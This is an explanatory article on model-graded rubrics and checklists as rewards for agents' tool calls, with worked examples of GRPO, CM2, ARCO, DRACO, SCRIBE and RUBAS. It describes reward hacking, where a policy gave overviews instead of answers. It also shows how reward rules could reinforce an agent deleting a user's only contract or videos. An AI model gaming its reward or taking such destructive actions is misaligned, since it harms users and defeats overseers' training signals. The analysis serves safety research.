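# Model-Graded Rubrics and Checklists as Rewards for Agents' Tool Calls

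## How written checklists became rewards for agents

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains language models on tasks that no simple program can grade. The model attempts a task, and a second language model (the grader) compares the attempt with a written list of criteria. The grader's verdicts are converted into a number, the reward, and training adjusts the first model to increase it. The list is called a rubric, and its criteria are called items. A checklist is a rubric whose items are all yes-or-no questions. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "rubric" to educational measurement, where a rubric turns an implicit sense of quality into criteria that different markers can apply in the same way.

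Researchers first used the method to improve written answers. In 2026 they extended it to agents, which are models that take actions as well as write. An agent's mistakes can destroy a file or send an email to the wrong person.

### Agents, tool calls and runs

An agent is a language model that can call outside functions, known as tools. A tool call is one use of a tool with its arguments, such as a delete function and the path of the file to delete. Suppose a user asks an agent to "clear unnecessary files" from a full Downloads folder, which holds some old installers and the only copy of a scanned contract. The agent might list the folder's contents, open files with unclear names, ask the user a question, and then delete the installers.

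In each step, the agent reasons in text and then either calls a tool or replies to the user. If it calls a tool, the tool's response, such as a list of file names or an error message, joins the history that the agent reads before its next step. A run is the whole sequence of steps from the request to the last reply, which many papers call a trajectory or rollout. *CM2* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) also uses a unit between the step and the run, called a turn, which starts with a message from the user and ends with the agent's reply. One turn can include many tool calls.

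### From a reward to a change in behaviour

Reinforcement learning can train a model without showing it correct attempts. The model, or policy, tries the task and receives a reward, and the training algorithm then updates its parameters to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely and poorly rewarded behaviour less likely. The simplest kind of reward is an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the task succeeded at the end. Outcome rewards suit arithmetic and programming, where a script can compare an answer with the known one or run tests. They are less suited to tidying the Downloads folder, because a script can't determine which files this user considers unnecessary, and the agent can leave the folder tidy but lose a contract in the process.

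A reward on its own does not settle whether training should reinforce a run. A score of 0.4 may be excellent on a hard task and poor on an easy one. Training methods therefore compare the reward with a baseline, and the result of the comparison is the advantage. Many rubric experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which takes its baseline from the policy's own attempts. The policy attempts the same task several times, and each run receives

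advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

In an invented example, four runs of the file task earn rewards of 1.0, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.3, so the advantages are +1.67, −0.33, −0.33 and −1.00. Training makes the choices in the best run more likely and those in the other three less likely. That includes the choices in the two runs at 0.4, which did something right but scored below the group's mean.

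*OR Else* (2026), a paper on the update rule that follows this calculation, notes that implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when all four rewards are identical. Every run in such a group gets an advantage of zero, so the policy learns nothing from it. The paper also points to the convention for the standard deviation. Dividing the sum of squared differences by three instead of four, as statisticians do for a sample, lowers the best run's advantage from 1.67 to 1.44.

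The division also magnifies small differences between a grader's scores. Suppose a grader scores four equally good runs at 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.52, where the extra 0.02 is noise. The fourth run then receives an advantage of about 1.73, slightly more than the perfect run received above. Zhang and colleagues give this amplification as a reason to prefer yes/no items, because they expect a grader to be more consistent on these than on an open-ended score.

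Basic GRPO also applies the same advantage to everything the agent wrote in a run. If the agent sensibly listed the folder but then deleted the contract, both tool calls get the same advantage. More elaborate rules assign credit to individual steps, but they all still need a reward.

### From a rubric to a number

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out the calculation in a form that recurs in later work. Each task has k items. Item j carries a weight w, which expresses its importance, and receives a verdict c, which is 1 if the attempt meets the item and 0 if it does not. The reward is

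r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

or, in words, the weighted share of items met. Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards comparable between a task with seven items and a task with twenty. *Dr.Credit* (2026), which deals with agents that search for information and write up an answer, restates the formula with scores anywhere between 0 and 1 in place of the strict verdicts.

Gunjal and colleagues call this explicit aggregation. The grader judges each item separately, and the formula combines the judgments. The researchers compare it with implicit aggregation, in which the grader reads all the items with their importance labels, weighs them itself, and gives the answer one overall rating from 1 to 10, which they rescale to between 0 and 1. Implicit aggregation did best in their experiments. They found fixed weighted sums potentially brittle and hard to tune, but easier to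 interpret, and left the choice to practitioners. For tool calls, losing interpretability is arguably the more serious drawback, since a single 6 out of 10 does not show whether the agent failed to ask or failed to look.

The same formula covers a task with one checkable answer. The checklist has a single item, "the answer matches the known answer", with a weight of 1, so the reward is (1 × c) / 1 = c, which is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the established approach for mathematics and code, and Gunjal and colleagues present it as the special case in which k equals 1. In the general case, the verdict comes from a language model instead of a program. A language model may give different verdicts on whether the same explanation is adequate, whereas a program that compares two numbers returns the same result every time.

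Gunjal and colleagues tested the idea by training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, on about 20,000 science questions, sampling sixteen answers to each. Stronger models wrote a rubric for every question from a reference answer, with 7.5 items on average. For a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis, one essential item requires the answer to recommend about 150 mEq over the first four hours, and a less important one requires it to explain why only a partial correction is safe. For explicit aggregation, the researchers turned the items' labels into weights: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfalls. They phrased pitfalls so that avoiding the error counts as meeting the item.

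The best rubric variant achieved relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with scoring criteria by physicians, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The baseline was a grader that rated answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Gunjal and colleagues kept both figures when the paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026.

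Part of the larger gain, on HealthBench, may reflect a fit to that grader's particular biases, because GPT-4o-mini served as grader in both training and evaluation. The multiple-choice test largely avoids this problem, and the gain there is much smaller. In a further comparison on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, training on bare ratings led to a score of 23.9%, training on ratings by a grader that could see a reference answer led to 31.7%, and training on rubrics derived from reference answers led to 35.9%. Showing the grader a good reference answer, without any rubric, therefore produced about two thirds of the improvement that rubrics produced over bare ratings.

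### Rules, checklists and anchors for written answers

Grading small propositions and adding up the verdicts is older than *Rubrics as Rewards*. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI wanted a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests briefly and without a lecture, and to answer harmless ones. They had observed that language models are more accurate at classifying specific features of a text, such as whether it contains an apology, than at rating a reply against a long policy. So they broke the policy into yes/no propositions, such as "the reply contains judgmental language", and had a grader model estimate the probability that each was true.

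Rules then ranked the combinations. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, a short apology with a clear refusal was ideal, a judgmental refusal was worse, and compliance was unacceptable. The researchers fitted a weight for each feature using synthetic replies with known rankings. They then added the weighted sum of the features to the score from an ordinary reward model, a separate network trained on human preferences about helpfulness.

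The main measure was an F1 score, which falls if either safety or usefulness is low. Training with rule-based rewards scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for training on human safety feedback. But a baseline trained only to be helpful already scored 95.8, so the gain over that model was 1.3 points. This result is about the safety of what a chatbot writes, not what an agent does.

Mu and colleagues wrote their propositions once, for whole classes of request. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) had a model write a new checklist for each of 130,000 user instructions. The researchers gave the model several answers of varying quality and had it list the ways an answer could fail, then rate each item's importance from 0 to 100. Although the items were yes/no questions, the grader scored each from 0 to 100, and the researchers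 averaged 25 scores per item to reduce the variance. When a short program could check an item exactly, such as whether a text contains three commas, they averaged in the program's result too.

The weighted average then determined which of two answers was better. The policy learned from these pairs by direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Training therefore involved no group of runs and no GRPO advantage. In early trials the policy sometimes gave an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, a sign of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward while doing worse at what the reward was meant to measure. The researchers then gave every checklist the same extra item, which required a direct and relevant reply.

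Checklist feedback was the only reward source in the study that improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all five benchmarks. The share of answers that met every constraint rose by 4 points on FollowBench, the score on InFoBench rose by 6 points, and the win rate on Arena-Hard rose by 3 points. However, a conventional reward model did much better than checklist feedback on AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation.

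A month later, *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) reported on a collection of more than 10,000 rubrics written by humans, language models, or both together. Each criterion has a description, a weight and an ordered set of score tiers. The method starts from the weighted sum of the scores and adds other mechanisms, including a veto that cancels the reward from all other criteria if the model fails a critical one. Training on about 5,000 examples raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model's average on seven mostly open-ended benchmarks from 65.29 to 70.50, but its score on IFEval, a test of exact instruction-following, fell by 1.85 points. "Anchor" in the title refers to using rubrics to hold a model to a writing style. The term "score anchor" is narrower and means a written description or example that fixes what a given score or verdict means. The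 paper's score tiers can serve as score anchors.

These gains concern the quality of written answers, and they were measured on small models that later ones have overtaken. Gunjal and colleagues listed tool use and agentic tasks among the areas that still needed validation, and researchers soon extended rubric rewards to them. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) gave each synthetic tool-use task a rubric of subgoals, such as checking logs before a rollback, and a list of forbidden behaviours, any one of which reduces the reward to zero. Zhang and colleagues wrote checklists for every turn of a dialogue, and gave each item a condition for passing, examples of failure and a list of other items that the agent must satisfy first. *RUBAS* (2026) applied rubric rewards to agent safety.

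### A rubric for one delete call

For the Downloads folder, a rubric with four items covers the delete call reasonably well. The invented example below compares two agents. The selective agent lists the folder, opens the unclear files, and deletes only the installers, but never checks with the user. The sweeping agent asks "Shall I go ahead?", receives a yes, and deletes everything in the folder without reading it, including the contract.

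| Item | Selective call | Sweeping call |
|---|---|---|
| Does the call act on the folder that the user meant? | yes | yes |
| Did the agent inspect the contents before deleting them? | yes | no |
| Did the agent ask the user to confirm the deletion? | no | yes |
| Does the call leave alone everything outside the request? | yes | no |
| Reward with equal weights | 3/4 = 0.75 | 2/4 = 0.50 |

With equal weights, the selective call scores higher, and in a GRPO group of just these two calls it would have an advantage of +1 and the sweeping call −1. If the rubric's author decides that confirmation matters most and gives it a weight of 3, leaving the others at 1, the selective call scores 3/6, or 0.50, and the sweeping call 4/6, or 0.67. The advantages swap, and training reinforces the agent that destroyed the contract, even though the calls are the same and every verdict is still correct.

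Ties are also a problem. If the folder had contained only installers, the sweeping call would have met the last item by luck and earned 0.75, the same as the selective call, even though the sweeping agent never looked and the selective agent's failure was that it never asked. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) object more generally that summed points can give different patterns of verdicts the same reward. They also object that fixed points express how much an item should count, not how well it separates the attempts being compared. They instead use a statistical model from educational testing that treats the whole pattern of verdicts as evidence of quality. Across four sets of medical, scientific and general tasks, this method scored a modest 1.7 points above GRPO.

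A rule like the one in *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* handles the contract more bluntly. If the rubric forbids deleting anything outside the request, the sweeping call earns zero whatever the weights. The rule helps only if whoever wrote the rubric foresaw the behaviour and the grader recognises it.

The grader can judge the choice of folder from the delete call, which contains only a function name and a path. It needs the earlier steps to judge whether the agent had inspected the files or asked the user, so Zhang and colleagues show it the history of the run up to the current step along with the checklist items.

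### Four design questions

The four items above would be of little use for an agent that books flights. A developer could either write one fixed rubric general enough for every task or have a model generate items for each task. According to Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, fixed principles must transfer from one input to another, while generated items depend on the reliability of both the model that writes them and the grader.

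It is also unclear how many items a rubric needs. A longer list can catch more faults, but it requires more grading if each item gets a separate verdict, and each fault lowers the reward less. If all items have equal weight, breaching the request by deleting the contract lowers the reward by 0.25 on a four-item list and by 0.05 on a twenty-item list. Even with 10,000 rubrics, Huang and colleagues listed the effect of granularity and scale among their open questions.

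Rubrics also differ in how they anchor scores, meaning how clearly they state what earns each one. Suppose the user answers the sweeping agent's question with "I suppose so". Unless the item defines confirmation, the grader has to decide whether this counts. A rating from 1 to 10 leaves more to the grader's interpretation than a yes/no verdict with a stated condition for passing. How much do written anchors improve agreement between graders, and do they make a lenient grader stricter?

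The remaining question is about harm that arises only from a combination of calls. Suppose the contract does have a copy in a backup folder, and the user has asked the agent to remove duplicates from both places. Deleting either the file in Downloads or the backup is harmless as long as the other remains, but an agent that deletes both loses the contract. Would a grader that judges each call on its own notice this, and would a grader that reads the whole run do any better?

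## Formal rules for turning verdicts into credit for a tool call

After a grader decides which items an agent met, the training method still has to assign credit to individual tool calls. Basic GRPO doesn't distinguish between the calls in a run, but three methods from 2026 divide the credit more finely. CM2 gives credit for an item at the step where the agent first meets it. ARCO trains a second model to score every step. DRACO grades the finished run and then shifts credit towards the steps that the grader cites as reasons for its verdicts.

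All three rules were tested on task success but not on safety, so the following conclusions about harmful calls are deduced from the formulas alone.

All three also assign credit to steps, which are not always single calls. A CM2 step can contain several tool calls, and a DRACO step is a block of code that can loop over a whole folder. If one step deletes both the installers and the contract, the two deletions get the same credit.

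### CM2: payment when an item flips

In the checklists that Zhang and colleagues use, the weights for each turn add up to 1. After every step, the grader checks the items against the run so far. Item c pays at step s if

- the agent had met all of the item's prerequisites before step s,
- the agent had not met the item itself before step s, and
- the agent has met it after step s.

The payment r is 1 if all of this holds and 0 otherwise. The reward for a run with L turns is the average of its turn rewards:

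R = (1/L) × the sum, over all turns, steps and items, of w × r

Each item can change from unmet to met only once, and the weights in a turn add up to 1, so R stays between 0 and 1 however many steps the agent takes.

Suppose the request to clear the Downloads folder takes one turn and has this invented checklist:

| Item | Weight | Prerequisite |
|---|---|---|
| Listing: a tool response shows the folder's contents | 0.3 | none |
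| Deletion: the installers are gone and every other file remains | 0.5 | listing |
| Warning: the final reply mentions that the contract is the only copy | 0.2 | listing |

The agent lists the folder (reward 0.3), opens a file with an unclear name (0), deletes the installers (0.5) and replies with the warning (0.2). The total reward for the run is 1.0.

The prerequisites make credit depend on the order of the agent's calls. An agent that deleted the installers before listing the folder would never receive the 0.5, because the deletion item would flip while its prerequisite was still unmet. An agent that did both in the same step would also miss it, since the prerequisite has to hold before the step begins. This suits destructive calls because the agent gets no credit for a correct deletion made without first listing the folder.

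However, the formula has no term for an item that becomes false again. If the agent deleted the installers at step 3 and the contract at step 4, it would keep the 0.5 it had already received for the deletion item. Restoring the contract would then flip the item to true a second time. Zhang and colleagues assume that each item flips only once, and the reward's upper limit of 1 depends on that assumption.

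The next stage turns these rewards into advantages, and Zhang and colleagues define three versions of it. The run-level version compares the rewards of whole runs, as in basic GRPO. Suppose the run above belongs to a group of four. A second run omits the warning and scores 0.8, and the other two only list the folder and score 0.3 each. The mean is 0.6. Zhang and colleagues set the standard deviation in the GRPO formula to 1, so the advantages are simply the differences from the mean, which are +0.4, +0.2, −0.3 and −0.3. This keeps the formula from magnifying noise in the grader's scores.

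The turn-level version makes the same comparison separately for each turn, so a poor second turn does not reduce the credit for a good first one. In a one-turn example, the two versions give the same result.

The step-level version needs an extra rule because the flip reward gives no credit for preparation. In the example above, opening the unclear file earned nothing, although it may have kept the agent from deleting the contract. Zhang and colleagues therefore "backfill" the reward. An item is eligible at a step if the agent has met its prerequisites but not yet the item itself. A step receives a reward of 1 for each eligible item that flips at that step or later in the turn.

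The baseline b for an item is the share of runs in the group that earned it: 1.0 for the listing, 0.5 for the deletion and 0.25 for the warning. With the standard deviation set to 1, the advantage of a step is

A = (sum of w × (backfilled payment − b) over eligible items) / (sum of w over eligible items)

For the run that met all three items, this gives:

| Step | Eligible items | Calculation | Advantage |
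|---|---|---|---|
| List the folder | listing | 0.3 × (1 − 1) / 0.3 | 0 |
| Open the unclear file | deletion, warning | (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75) / 0.7 | +0.57 |
| Delete the installers | deletion, warning | (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75) / 0.7 | +0.57 |
| Reply with the warning | warning | 0.2 × 0.75 / 0.2 | +0.75 |

The listing gets no credit because every run in the group did it. The warning gets the most credit despite its low weight. It is rare in the group, and its weight cancels out because it is the only item still eligible at that step. In the two runs that scored 0.3, every step after the listing has an advantage of −0.43.

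Backfilling rewards a step based on when it occurs, regardless of what it contributes. If the agent had emailed the list of files to a stranger at step 2 instead of opening the unclear file, that step would still have received +0.57. Five pointless steps before the deletion would each have received the same reward. The run-level version, which Zhang and colleagues used for their final model, neither singles out such steps nor penalises them.

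In longer dialogues, the user's messages come from a recorded conversation, so the run ends early if the agent fails an item that the next message depends on. The notation gives each run its own number of turns, L. If L counts only the turns that a run reached, a run that scores 0.8 in the first turn and ends there averages 0.8. A run that scores 1.0 and then 0.5 averages 0.75, so it ranks below the run that failed a required item.

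### ARCO: step scores that add up to the outcome

CM2 needs a checklist before training starts. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARCO*, instead train a second model, the rubric model, alongside the agent. After each action, the rubric model reads the question, the history and the action, writes K criteria for that one step, and gives the action K scores between −1 and 1. The step's score is their mean:

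s = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_K) / K

The main experiments use K = 3. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.3 and −0.3 give a step score of 0.3. The rubric model produces these scores through a numerical output layer, so it never writes a verdict.

Tian and colleagues first train the rubric model to imitate criteria and scores by GPT-5.4. After that, nobody tells it what score an individual step deserves. The only evidence is the outcome R of the whole run, which is 1 if the agent's final answer exactly matches the known one and 0 if it does not. For a run with T steps, the rubric model learns by reducing

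(s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T − R)²

A second term in the loss penalises the model if the wording of its criteria drifts too far from what it learned by imitation. Without it, the model could reduce the loss with meaningless text that happens to produce convenient scores.

Suppose an agent makes two searches and then submits a correct answer, and the rubric model scores the three steps 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4. The scores add up to 0.7, so the loss is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Its derivative with respect to each score is 2 × (0.7 − 1) = −0.6. The loss therefore pushes all three scores up equally, even if one of the searches was useless. The loss is zero whenever the scores add up to 1, whether they are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 or 0.9, −0.4 and 0.5.

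The rubric model can still learn to tell steps apart, because it applies the same parameters to every run. An action that appears mostly in successful runs will tend to get a higher score than one that appears mostly in failures. The rule also limits the credit for lucky guesses. If an agent guesses immediately, and such guesses are right one time in ten, the score that minimises the average loss is 0.1.

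To train the agent, Tian and colleagues add up the scores from each step to the end of the run, a quantity called the reward-to-go. For scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, it is 1.0 at the first step, 0.8 at the second and 0.5 at the third. Early steps have more scores ahead of them, so each step needs a baseline from its own position. The advantage is

A_t = α × (reward-to-go at step t − average reward-to-go at that position)

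where α is a scaling factor. The positions are the first search, the second search and so on, with a separate one for the last action. If the averages were 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, and α were 1, the three steps would have advantages of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2.

The construction trains the step scores to agree with the run's outcome. If the loss reaches zero, the step scores of a failed run add up to 0, so a series of impressive-looking steps can't earn the run any credit overall. During training the agreement is only approximate. Tian and colleagues call the construction "a simple sum constraint" and suggest that richer supervision could give sharper credit.

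Agreement with the outcome becomes a problem when the outcome measures only task success. Suppose a user needs 5 GB of free space, and a script checks whether the agent has freed it. A careful agent lists the folder and deletes the installers, but frees only 3 GB and fails. A reckless agent takes the same two steps, then deletes the user's videos and succeeds. Let the scores be a for the listing, b for the first deletion and h for the deletion of the videos. For the loss to be zero on both runs,

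a + b = 0 and a + b + h = 1, so h = 1

The harmful call must receive the highest possible score. The rubric model might have learned from GPT-5.4 to score such a deletion at −1, but the loss would push it away from that score. The penalty on wording would not prevent this, because it protects only the text of the criteria, not the scores. The rubric model could keep writing "deletes only what the user asked for" while assigning a score that rewards the opposite.

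A harmful step can also gain credit through its reward-to-go. If the harmful step scored −0.5 and the next two steps scored 0.7 and 0.8, its reward-to-go would still be 1.0.

Including harm in the outcome would help. If R were 0 for any run that lost the user's files, the same equations would give h = 0, so the harmful call would earn nothing but would score no worse than an honest failure. Giving it a negative score in this example would require a negative outcome, such as −1 for a run that causes damage. Tian and colleagues had no reason to consider this, because their agent could only search a supplied set of passages and submit an answer.

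### DRACO: moving credit within a finished run

A developer may have no reliable check of success to begin with. Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *DRACO*, train agents without one. The agent attempts each task six times. A grader proposes criteria from the instruction and from the six runs, merges them into one list, and marks each run on each criterion as pass, fail or not applicable. The method discards criteria that all the runs passed, since these cannot separate one run from another. If a run has p passes and f fails on the remaining criteria, its reward is

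R = (p − f) / (p + f)

which lies between −1 and 1, or is 0 if no criterion applies. GRPO then turns the six rewards into advantages in the usual way.

In a separate call, the grader cites one or more steps responsible for each pass or fail. If the agent failed to do something, the grader cites the step where the omission mattered most, such as a delete call made without asking the user first. The quality Q of a step is the share of passes among the verdicts that cite it, so a step cited by two passes and two fails has a Q of 0.5. A step without citations takes the average Q of the cited steps.

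The weight w of each step depends on the sign of the run's advantage A:

- w = Q if A is zero or positive, so that the good steps of a better-than-average run gain most
- w = 1 − Q if A is negative, so that the bad steps of a worse-than-average run lose most

Basic GRPO applies A to every token, so a run whose steps contain N tokens receives a total push of A × N. DRACO keeps that total and gives each step a share of it in proportion to its weight. If W is the sum of all the weights, step j receives a total of A × N × w_j / W. Dividing by the number of tokens in the step, n_j, gives the advantage for each token:

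a_j = A × N × w_j / (n_j × W)

Multiplying a_j by n_j and adding up the steps shows that the total stays the same:

sum of n_j × a_j = A × N × (sum of w_j) / W = A × N

In the example below, an agent inspects the folder in 100 tokens, deletes the installers after 300 tokens of reasoning and code, and deletes the contract in another 100. The pass fractions are 1, 0.5 and 0, so the weights add up to 1.5 whether the advantage is +1 or −1.

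| Step | Tokens | Q | Total in basic GRPO, A = +1 | Total in DRACO, A = +1 | Total in DRACO, A = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the folder | 100 | 1 | 100 | 333 | 0 |
| Delete the installers | 300 | 0.5 | 300 | 167 | −167 |
| Delete the contract | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | −333 |
| Whole run | 500 | | 500 | 500 | −500 |

With A = +1, each token of the inspection has an advantage of 3.33, and each token of the second step has 0.56. Padding the reasoning in the second step would not increase that step's share of the total, whereas in basic GRPO it would. Dividing the work into more steps, however, does change the shares. If the agent inspected the folder in two 50-token steps, each with a Q of 1, the weights would add up to 2.5, and the inspection's total advantage would be 400 instead of 333. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge this effect but treat step boundaries as fixed because each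 block of code is one step, although the agent can still choose how many blocks to write.

The formula also never pushes a step in the opposite direction to the run as a whole. Gandhi and colleagues present this as protection against a grader that wrongly blames a good step, but it also prevents the method from punishing a bad step in a better-than-average run. With A = +1, the deletion of the contract receives 0, which is better than the 100 it would receive from basic GRPO, but training still does nothing to discourage it.

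Training can reinforce a poor run if it scores above its group's average. Gandhi and colleagues trace a run from their logs that passed two criteria and failed three. Its reward was −0.2, but the group's mean was lower, so training reinforced it. If most of the agent's attempts are careless, the least careless one gets a positive advantage, and its worst step gets at least zero.

DRACO also ignores severity, which CM2 can account for through its weights. If the deletion of the contract also gets a pass for freeing space, its Q rises from 0 to 0.5, and with A = +1 the three steps receive 250, 125 and 125. The destructive step gets positive credit because the fail for destroying the only copy of a document and the pass for saving disk space count equally.

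These fractions are usually computed from very few verdicts. In Gandhi and colleagues' training run, the median number of criteria citing a step was one and the mean was 1.95, so a single verdict often sets Q to 0 or 1. In the logged run, one broad criterion cited six of the seven steps and was the only one that cited the first two. That single verdict gave the first two steps a Q of 1 and three times the total credit of the weakest steps.

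When all the verdicts on a run agree, the weights are usually equal, so DRACO cannot distinguish between the steps. Gandhi and colleagues found that 48.1% of runs over the course of training had either verdicts that all agreed or no remaining criteria. They describe the resulting update as exactly basic GRPO, but their formula gives a slightly different result when the verdicts agree. In the example, each step would receive a total of about 167, while basic GRPO would give them 100, 300 and 100. The method does return to basic GRPO if the grader cites no steps or if every weight is zero.

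### SCRIBE: criteria for reusable skills

*SCRIBE* (Jiang and Ferraro, 2026) writes criteria for recurring skills, which are larger than a single call and smaller than a whole task. It clusters past runs into a library of skill descriptions, each with a scoring guide from 0 to 3 and a list of common mistakes with their scores. A small router model divides a new run into subgoals and matches each to a skill, and a grader then scores the subgoal against that skill's guide. For the skill of handling a request that the agent can't fully carry out, inventing a tool's output or giving unsafe guidance scores 0, saying "I can't" without suggesting what to do next scores 1, and refusing when a workable alternative exists scores 2. *SCRIBE* rebuilds the clusters every 1,000 training steps, and its library for tool use grew from 472 clusters to 503. A weighted average of the subgoal scores makes up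 0.3 of the reward, and the final answer makes up 0.7.

SCRIBE evaluates a run in more detail, but the reward is still a single number for the whole run, so it doesn't assign credit to particular steps. The reward also depends mostly on whether the run succeeds. Suppose a successful run has four equally weighted subgoals, three scored 3 and an unsafe one scored 0. If the scores are rescaled to between 0 and 1, the reward is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.925. A run that gets full marks on every subgoal but fails the task gets 0.3.

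A calibration step could weaken the safety criterion further. Jiang and Ferraro check how often runs with each score went on to succeed, and raise a low score if its success rate matches that of a higher one. This makes sense for a score meant to predict success, but it would also raise the score of an unsafe shortcut that works as often as the safe method, much as ARCO's loss would raise the score of the deleted videos.

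### How many times each method calls the grader

Finer-grained credit usually requires more grading. The table compares the methods for a run of 20 steps in one turn, with five checklist items for CM2.

| Method | When it calls the grader | Calls for the run |
|---|---|---|
| CM2 | after every step, for each item | 100, or 20 if one call covers all five items |
| ARCO | after every step, to write criteria and score them | 20 |
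| SCRIBE | for each subgoal, after one pass by the router | depends on the number of subgoals |
| DRACO | after the run has finished | about 3.3 |

CM2 has two figures because Zhang and colleagues describe sending the grader all the items for a turn, but their published prompt contains only one item. DRACO needs about 20 calls for a group of six runs. One call writes criteria from the task, one merges the lists, and three for each run propose criteria, score the run and cite steps. The number of calls does not grow with the length of the run.

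Checking each step separately can also require the grader to read more text. If each step adds the same amount and the grader rereads the history each time, 20 checks cover 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 steps' worth of text. DRACO's calls include each run in full four times, counting the merge, so a 20-step run takes 80 steps' worth. Caching repeated text between calls can narrow the gap.

Fewer grader calls do not necessarily cost less, because the graders differ in size. Zhang and colleagues used a model with 3 billion active parameters, and Tian and colleagues' rubric model was about as small. Gandhi and colleagues mainly used GPT-5.4, which cost $1,607 for 100 training steps of 96 runs each, or about 17 cents a run. Grading with the agent's own model reduced the total to $316.

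### Whether the cited step was responsible

The guarantees above hold regardless of which steps the grader blames or praises. In the example with A = −1, the grader blames the deletion of the contract, and the three steps receive 0, −167 and −333. If it instead blamed the inspection and praised the deletion, the totals would be −333, −167 and 0. They would still add up to −500 and every sign would still be correct, but training would discourage the agent from inspecting the folder.

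Sometimes it isn't obvious which step to penalize. Suppose the agent opened the contract, misread it as a duplicate, and then deleted it. The mistake happened during the inspection, but the deletion did the damage. Penalizing the deletion might teach the agent to delete less, while penalizing the inspection might teach it to read more carefully or to skip reading altogether.

Tian and colleagues tested ARCO's criteria by showing GPT-4o-mini a set of them alongside four actions from the same run and asking which action they were written for. It chose correctly in 42% to 55% of cases, depending on the dataset and the model, compared with 25% by chance. The criteria therefore have some connection to their steps, but a criterion can describe a step accurately even if that step had no effect on the result.

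A more direct test would be to restart the run just before the cited step, substitute a different action and see whether the verdict changes. Gandhi and colleagues instead judged DRACO by how well the trained agents completed tasks. They concede that this does not show whether DRACO credited the right steps, since an agent can improve despite misplaced credit or fail to improve despite correct credit.

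## A safety training experiment with rubrics for tools and arguments

The experiments with CM2, ARCO and DRACO measured whether agents completed their tasks. In *RUBAS* (June 2026), researchers at Tsinghua University and Huawei measured whether training made agents safer. They trained three models on rubrics that cover an agent's tool calls as well as its final reply. On Qwen3-8B, the rubrics lowered the average risk across four safety benchmarks from 52.7% to 15.9%, compared with 24.2% and 26.0% for two simpler rewards. The rubrics did only slightly better than those rewards on a second model, and they lowered risk by just 9 points on the third.

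### Items that code can check

A RUBAS rubric has four dimensions. Tool-use items cover which tools the agent calls, in what order and how often. Argument items cover the values it passes to the tools, such as a file path or a payment amount. Response items cover the safety of the final reply, and helpfulness items cover whether the agent did what the user legitimately wanted.

For each task, GPT-5.1 picks the relevant dimensions and writes items by filling in templates. One template requires a call to a tool that GPT-5.1 selects from the task, such as a web search. Others forbid a tool, cap the number of calls, require one tool before another, keep an amount between 0 and 1,000, or forbid a text pattern in the reply. In the prompt, the researchers warn GPT-5.1 against forbidding a word like "drugs", because a safe refusal may well repeat it. They discard any rubric that refers to a nonexistent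 tool parameter.

The items are therefore generated, but from a fixed set of templates. Ordinary code then checks almost all of them against the log of the run. The exception is "must refuse", for which a safety classifier, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, checks whether the final reply is a refusal. So RUBAS tests items written by a language model much more than it tests a language model's verdicts, because errors or inconsistency in grading a run could hardly affect the result.

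Code checks also require the rubric's author, GPT-5.1, to foresee more problems. A program can check whether a delete call names the scanned contract in the Downloads folder, but it can't account for the contract being the user's only copy unless GPT-5.1 wrote an item about that file.

### One reward for the whole run

The score for a dimension starts from p, the weighted share of its items that the run met, and rescales it to 2p − 1. A dimension with every item met scores +1, and one with every item failed scores −1. The reward is the weighted average of the dimension scores, with weights that depend on the type of task:

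| Type of task | Tool use | Arguments | Response | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful: the agent should refuse, or stop when the danger appears | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Sensitive: a legitimate goal, but mistakes are costly | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Benign: ordinary, low-risk work | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |

The researchers also tried letting GPT-5.1 set the weights for each task, with similar results.

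Clearing the Downloads folder would count as a sensitive task. The invented rubric below compares an agent that lists the folder and then deletes everything in it with one that lists it and stops to ask which files to remove.

| Dimension and weight | Items | Deletes everything | Stops to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, 2.5 | lists before deleting; uses only file tools | +1 | +1 |
| Arguments, 2.0 | paths lie in Downloads; no path names the contract | 0 | +1 |
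| Response, 1.5 | reply reveals no private data | +1 | +1 |
| Helpfulness, 2.5 | a delete call succeeds | +1 | −1 |
| Reward | | 6.5/8.5 = 0.76 | 3.5/8.5 = 0.41 |

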